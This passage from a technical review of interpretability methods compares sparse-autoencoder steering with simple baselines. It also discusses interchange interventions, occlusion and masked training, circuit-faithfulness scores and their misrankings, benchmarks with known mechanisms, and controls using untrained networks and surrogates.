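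| Layers of the larger model | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |

On several forums, SAEs came close to the score that AxBench reports for LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes little compute. They still did worse than prompting, despite the claim in the paper's full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and didn't run LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting improved when they switched to Stack Exchange tags, which they think may be because the model understands simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved too. Their best evidence comes from comparing SAEs with prompting on the same labels. With the new labels, SAEs almost caught up with prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears.

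They also varied parts of the set-up separately. The entries that their procedure selected steered better than random entries even with the original automatic labels, so the choice of entries matters as well as the labels. Sparsity made little difference. An earlier study had suggested that the link between how interpretable an entry is and how well it steers is strongest in very sparse SAEs, but they found little support for that prediction.

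AxBench and the reply are therefore mostly compatible. A typical SAE entry with its automatic name steers badly, but some entries steer well if researchers use labelled data to find them. However, the main attraction of SAEs was that they didn't need labels. A fair comparison would give the difference of averages and LoRA the same labelled data.

### Steering a feature the model doesn't use

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering confirms what an entry represents, because steering is a causal experiment. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (October 2026), Che and Li found a case where steering works well even though the model seems to make little use of the entry.

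Ferrando and colleagues had identified an SAE entry in Gemma 2 that is more active when a question names a person, film, city or song that the model doesn't know. Steering with it makes the model say that it can't answer. One might conclude that the model uses this entry to decide when to admit ignorance. But the steering adds a vector about twice as long as the activation itself, which pushes the entry far beyond any value it normally takes. Che and Li compared that with smaller changes, using 400 questions about unknown names each time:

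| Edit | Increase in answers that admit ignorance |
| --- | --- |
| Published steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | 46.0 points (from 33% to 79%) |
| The entry set to the value that steering reaches, at one token | 12.0 points |
| The entry set near the top of its natural range, at one token | 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2) |

This is close to a fair test. Che and Li fixed the entry, the place to edit and the measure on separate data before the final runs. A high natural value should change the model's answers if the model relies on the entry, but only unnatural values should change them if large edits work by triggering other computations. The results favour the second theory. Setting a refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so the test can detect a real effect.

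A second entry, which is more active for known names, gave a similar result. The model's accuracy is 11.2 points higher when a question uses the common name for something instead of a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered 10.6 points, but copying only the SAE entry's value recovered nothing (−0.2 points). The useful information was in the activation at that place in the network, but not in this entry.

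### Installing and removing a feature

Che and Li distinguish four claims about a feature: that it is associated with a concept, that it controls a behaviour, that it is sufficient for the behaviour, and that the model uses it. To test the last two, they run interchange interventions between an input that shows the behaviour and a similar one that doesn't.

Installation copies the feature's value from the first input into the second, and removal copies it from the second into the first. Each result is a fraction of the natural difference between the two inputs, so 1 means the swap accounts for all of it. A third test, rescue, damages the feature at one point in the network, restores its value at a later point, and measures how much of the lost behaviour returns.

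| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown-name SAE entry, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name SAE entry, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Difference-of-averages direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference-of-averages direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 SAE entries for singular and plural, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The Llama and Gemma directions show opposite patterns. Installing the Llama direction almost reproduces the behaviour, but removing it has little effect. We would expect this if the model admits ignorance whenever at least one of two signals is present, because removing one leaves the other. If the model needed both signals, removal would have a large effect and installation a small one, which is closer to the result for Gemma. Che and Li suggest that other components may also compensate for an edit, so low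 numbers for removal and rescue don't prove that a feature is unused.

The last row shows that SAE entries can score highly on all three tests. But the comparison is uneven, because the last row covers 147 entries at six places in a very small model, while the first two rows each cover one entry at one place. The numbers for the single entries are also uncertain. They come from 148 pairs of questions, and all four intervals include zero.

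Even the successful result depends on the method used to write the values into the network. When Che and Li tried a method that matched the requested SAE values much more exactly, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers read the activations, not the output of the SAE's encoder, so matching the encoder's values more closely may not reproduce the natural computation more closely.

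AxBench measures control, so an SAE entry could perform poorly on it and still be part of how the model works. Conversely, the entries that did well in the reply might be ones the model rarely relies on, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose steering strengths by how well the answers scored, not by the entries' normal values.

### Which theories predicted a ranking

Nie and colleagues have the best claim to a successful prediction. Their theory predicts that guided backpropagation and the gradient will give different results in a random network, whereas the rival theory predicted noise from both. The randomisation tests could have contradicted Nie and colleagues' prediction. Their theory predicts which method will fail a particular test, but it doesn't rank methods by usefulness.

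Han and colleagues correctly predicted that the best method would change with the type of perturbation. I give them only partial credit, since one could predict the same change from the units of the scores. Deng and colleagues mostly described a ranking rather than predicting one, and their revised principles rank the methods differently.

No theory of representation predicted the results of AxBench. The linear representation hypothesis can't explain why SAEs lost to a difference of averages, because both methods depend on it. The explanation that the SAEs' labels were bad came after the results. Jørgensen and Hansen then tested that explanation in a new experiment and found that better labels and better-chosen entries helped, but they haven't shown that SAEs would beat the difference of averages if both methods had the same data.

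## Whether the measures of performance can decide

When a theory's predicted ranking of methods disagrees with the measured ranking, either the theory or the measure may be wrong. Many of the measures so far involve removing something, such as a pixel or an attention head, and recording how the output changes. That change is informative only if the model still behaves sensibly after the removal, which ordinary training does not ensure.

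Suppose two networks learn to add x₁ and x₂ from examples in which both numbers lie between 1 and 2. The first network adds correctly everywhere. The second outputs 10 whenever x₁ is below 0.5, which never happened in training. At the input (1, 1) both output 2. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output to 1 in the first network and to 10 in the second, so occlusion scores x₁ as 1 in the first and −8 in the second, even though the networks behave identically on every input in the training range.

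Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this complaint about occlusion and SHAP. The usual replacements, such as zeros and random words, look like nothing in the training data, so the measured effect partly reflects how the model extrapolates. They propose two conditions for a faithful attribution:

- Agreement: the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone makes any change from a stated family.
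- Validity: training prepared the model for the altered states that those changes produce.

A gradient breaks the first condition when the user asks about a large change and the function is curved. Occlusion with zeros usually breaks the second condition.

### Training on text with gaps

The remedy is to train the model on text with masked words. Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, trained its language model Steerling-8B to restore missing words. Training replaces each word with a mask symbol with probability t, where t varies between 0 and 1. If t is drawn uniformly, every number of masked words is equally common in training, whether one or fifty. Masking a word then removes it in a way the model was trained to handle. Edits to internal concepts are valid if they keep the values within the range that the model normally produces.

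Validity solves the problem of extrapolation but not that of joint effects. In the earlier example, 0.8·(x₁ or x₂) + 0.2·x₃, the scores for x₁ and x₂ would still not reflect the effect of masking both. Agreement therefore holds if the family contains only single removals, because each score is then the measured effect by definition, but fails once the family includes pairs.

Low scores are also harder to interpret when a model has learned to fill gaps. If the model can infer a masked word from the rest of the sentence, its output hardly changes, even if it relied on that word when the word was present. The remedy does not help with models trained without masks. A company could finetune such a model on masked text, but the explanations would then describe the finetuned model, and Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from finetuning than from training with masks from the start.

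### Circuits of equal size

Removing signals inside a network causes similar problems. To test a circuit, a researcher replaces the signals from everything outside it and checks whether the circuit still behaves like the whole model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this test can rank a circuit above a better one of the same size. They matched sizes because a larger circuit would naturally preserve more of the behaviour.

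They started from published circuits for four tasks:

| Task | Size of the published circuit |
| --- | --- |
| Completing sentences like the one about Anna and Tom | 963 connections |
| Choosing a year later than the one in the prompt | 235 connections |
| Completing the documentation of a Python function | 24 connections |
| Predicting the letters of an acronym | 8 attention heads |

They removed k parts at random from each circuit and added k parts from outside it, with k ranging from one part to 75% of the circuit. They made 30 versions for each value of k. No search method produced these circuits, so a wrong ranking could only come from the scores.

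Every circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score is

F = −(average KL divergence of the circuit's predictions from the whole model's)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. Geng and colleagues computed F on 100 prompts in three ways, replacing the signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts (resampling), with averages or with zeros. The second score, Q, is the percentage of 100 new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the whole model. For the task about years, Q instead measures how often the circuit picks a later year. Q always uses resampling. A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

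With resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four tasks. Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that search methods had found, running each method 30 times per task. Besides EAP and EAP-IG, they used ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs:

| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
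| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |

A score unrelated to Q would misrank about half of the pairs that differ. Resampling misranks far fewer than half, while zeros misrank only slightly fewer. On the randomly altered circuits for the task about years, zeros did worse than chance, misranking 53.4% of pairs.

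The resampling errors are also mostly tiny. Across the four methods, F misranked 959 of 5,316 pairs, and the median gap in Q between the two circuits in a misranked pair was 0.67 points. On three of the tasks, Q rests on 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each), so 0.67 points is two answers. Another 100 prompts could easily reverse which circuit has the higher Q. The gap was 5 points or more in only 36 of the misranked pairs, less than 1% of all pairs. The errors with zeros are harder to dismiss, because the median gap among the randomly altered circuits was 14 points.

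### Two ideas of the better circuit

Some of the misrankings may not be mistakes. Suppose the whole model gives "Anna" a probability of 55% and "Tom" 45%. One circuit gives them 90% and 10%, and another gives 49% and 51%. Only the first circuit picks the same name as the model, so Q counts the first as right and the second as wrong. But the KL divergence is 0.41 for the first and 0.007 for the second, so F ranks the second higher. Most people would probably also say the second circuit is closer to the model.

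Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change near a tie can flip an answer. They also tried two other scores, based on the margin between right and wrong answers, and found similar rates of misranking with resampling (16.4% and 17.6%, against 18.0% for KL divergence). The misranking is therefore not specific to KL divergence, but it could still come from a general difference between scores that use the sizes of the probabilities and a score that depends only on the top answer.

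Q is also an intervention measure, because it uses resampled values for the cut connections. The 53.4% figure for zeros therefore shows that zeros and resampling rank circuits differently. It counts against zeros only because Q was computed with resampling. There are other reasons to distrust zeros, but this comparison isn't independent evidence against them.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals from outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so those parts no longer compute what they do in the whole model. A circuit can score well because it happens to work well with the replacement signals.

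For example, suppose a model outputs g·x + x/2, where x comes from the prompt and averages zero over all prompts, and g is a supporting signal that always equals 1. When x = 2, the output is 3. Circuit A keeps the route that multiplies x by g but leaves out the source of g. Circuit B keeps only the route that halves x.

| Signals outside the circuit | Output of A | Output of B | Closer to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
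| Averages | 2 | 1 | A |
| Zeros | 0 | 1 | B |
| Zeros, but with g restored | 2 | 1 | A |

The circuits are the same in every row. Zeros make A look worse because they switch off the signal that its multiplication needs. One could argue that A deserves the low score for leaving g out, and Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods test whether such supporting parts belong in the circuit.

To test their explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that F ranked in the wrong order on both sets of prompts and whose Q differed by at least 0.5 points. Half came from the four tasks above and half from models with known mechanisms. They then restored some of the outside signals to the values that the whole model produces on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals per pair, ten at each of five sizes, and counted a repair if F then ranked the better circuit higher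 on both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically one group with 17 connections.

The repairs show that the ranking depends heavily on the replacement signals. They are weaker evidence that restoring signals corrects the ranking, because Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. Restoring signals shifts the scores of both circuits, so the order may sometimes flip by chance. If each of 50 independent tries had a 6% chance of flipping it, about 95% of pairs would flip at least once. Finding the same flip on new prompts shows that it isn't peculiar to the first set, but doesn't show that it went in the right direction for the right reason. The obvious control is to run the same search on 100 correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses.

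The explanation also fits the resampling cases poorly, although 49 of those 50 were repaired. In these cases F and Q come from the same kind of altered run, so both contain the same kind of distortion. Their disagreement must have another cause, such as the difference between probabilities and top answers.

### Models with known mechanisms

Researchers can check a measure without relying on Q by using a model whose mechanism they already know. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to carry out specified computations. Geng and colleagues used ten of them, and the known circuits reproduced between 97.3% and 100% of the whole models' answers, as they should.

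The case against zeros is much stronger here. On one task, F with zeros ranked a randomly altered circuit above the known mechanism in 72% of comparisons, even though those altered circuits reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer answers than the known mechanism. F with resampling made this error in 1% of comparisons. A measure that is wrong as often as F with zeros can't be trusted to rank circuits in a model that nobody understands.

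But even the better measures can only reject bad circuits, not identify the right one among several good ones. On nine of the ten tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found reproduced more answers on average than the known circuit of the same size, and on the tenth they tied. F with resampling contradicted Q in only 0.3% of these comparisons, so the two measures mostly agree in ranking other circuits at least as high as the known one. The differences are small, at most about 2.5 points, and padding may partly explain them. Geng and colleagues had to expand one mechanism from 30 listed connections to 587 to make the known computation run properly as a set of connections. Another circuit with 587 connections could include the essential ones and have better padding.

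The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) ranks methods on a wider range of models and tasks. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, such as EAP-IG, and methods that learn which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search was best at finding the variables of an algorithm, while SAE features did no better than neurons, which is consistent with the poor results of SAEs in AxBench. However, MIB scores this task using interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search is trained on such interventions and SAEs are not, which gave it an advantage.

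MIB has no known circuits to compare with in ordinary language models. Barez and colleagues describe it as combining faithfulness scores across tasks, so its ranking of circuit methods has the same weaknesses as those scores. A failed test on a model with known mechanisms can prove that a method or measure is faulty. Passing such a test is weaker evidence about a large model, whose mechanisms nobody designed and which may be messier or contain spare copies. Geng and colleagues found more misranking in the pretrained models than in InterpBench (18.0% against 8.7% with resampling), though they warn that the tasks and the pools of circuits also differ.

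### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network provides the opposite control, as it did for alignment maps, because it should score low on a measure of learned structure. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with randomised weights. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained on the real models. They also scored about as well on automated interpretability, in which one language model names an entry and another uses the name to predict when the entry is active.

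A network with random weights still gives each word its own pattern of activations. An SAE can learn one entry for the word "bank", and the name "the word bank" will predict the entry's activity almost perfectly. The entry is easy to name because the text contains separate words, even though the network has learned nothing.

The result shows that a high average score is evidence of learned features only if it exceeds the score for an untrained copy of the model. It doesn't show that SAE entries from trained models are meaningless, because a trained model may have entries for abstract properties, such as sarcasm, that an untrained copy lacks, and an average over thousands of entries can hide this difference.

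A related control keeps the trained model and randomises the SAE instead. Madsen and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found random SAEs matched trained ones at helping simple probes and at editing the model's behaviour. A measure that gives the same score to trained and untrained networks may be responding to structure in the text, whereas equal scores for trained and random SAEs mean that training the SAE added nothing the measure can detect.

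### Matching the model and doing the task

All of this assumes that an explanation should match the model. Eshbaugh (2025) argues in *Faithful to What?* that a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a network, can match the network closely and still miss what makes it accurate. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a network has correctly learned the rule x₁ + 0.3·x₂x₃. The best linear surrogate is x₁. It explains 92% of the variation in the network's output, because the first term has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.09. The remaining 8% comes from 0.3·x₂x₃, which is the only part of the rule that the network has learned and a linear model can't represent.

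Eshbaugh's main example predicts medical insurance costs. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each model explains:

| Model | R² for the actual costs |
| --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained to imitate the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate has an R² of 0.92 for the network's predictions, yet its R² for the costs is 0.11 lower than an ordinary linear model's. If the surrogate were the best linear fit to the network's predictions and all the scores came from the same data, that gap would be the linear part of the network's error, which is 0.13 in total. A simple linear correction would then raise the network's R² to about 0.98. That seems unlikely, so some of the gap probably comes from how the surrogate was fitted or tested.

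His experiment on California house prices is more convincing. He trained a network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and tested it in that range and on the richest 10%. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in both (an R² of about 0.65). But it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately in the richest districts, where the network was extrapolating. How well the surrogate matched the network therefore didn't show which of the two was more accurate. These are small networks that predict one number, so the results show that the gap can occur, but not how often it matters in language models.

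This is an objection to using a 92% match as evidence that the explanation contains the reason for the network's success. It does not apply to an explanation meant only to describe the network. An auditor looking for a network's mistakes, for example, wants a surrogate that copies them. The same distinction appears in Geng and colleagues' study. On most tasks, a circuit scores higher on Q if it repeats the model's mistakes, but on the task about years it scores higher if it corrects them.

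### What a measure needs before it can choose

Barez and colleagues recommend judging methods on five things: whether the scores match measured effects, how much of the behaviour they cover, whether they are stable, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the result. They admit that their formulas are not the only reasonable ones and that any pass mark may be arbitrary. A method can do well on some criteria and badly on others, so the list makes reports more complete but does not settle which theory is right.

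Their advice to compare a circuit with random sets of components of the same size matters more here. On one InterpBench task, circuits with three quarters of their connections replaced at random still gave the whole model's answer 90% of the time, against 97% for the known mechanism. Anyone who saw the 90% alone would think such a circuit was nearly right. A measure can be used to choose between theories only if the difference in score between the real mechanism and a random substitute is larger than the variation in scores between sets of prompts.

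The ranking also has to stay the same under reasonable changes in the replacement signals, unless there is a reason to prefer one kind. Validity can be such a reason, since a value that occurs in the model's normal use is a better replacement than one that never does. The measure also should not be the quantity that one of the competing methods was trained to improve. On InterpBench, Geng and colleagues had EAP and EAP-IG search for circuits using KL divergence, so a good F there partly shows that the search achieved its objective.

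Finally, the theories have to predict different values of the measure. One theory of SAEs is that training finds units the model uses, and a rival is that any dictionary of the same size would work as well. If a researcher swaps the same number of entries between two runs with each dictionary, keeping every value within its natural range, the first theory predicts that the trained dictionary will transfer more of the behaviour than a random one, while the rival predicts no difference. Korznikov and colleagues' result on editing favours the rival, provided that their editing score can distinguish a correct dictionary from a random one in a model where the correct dictionary is known.
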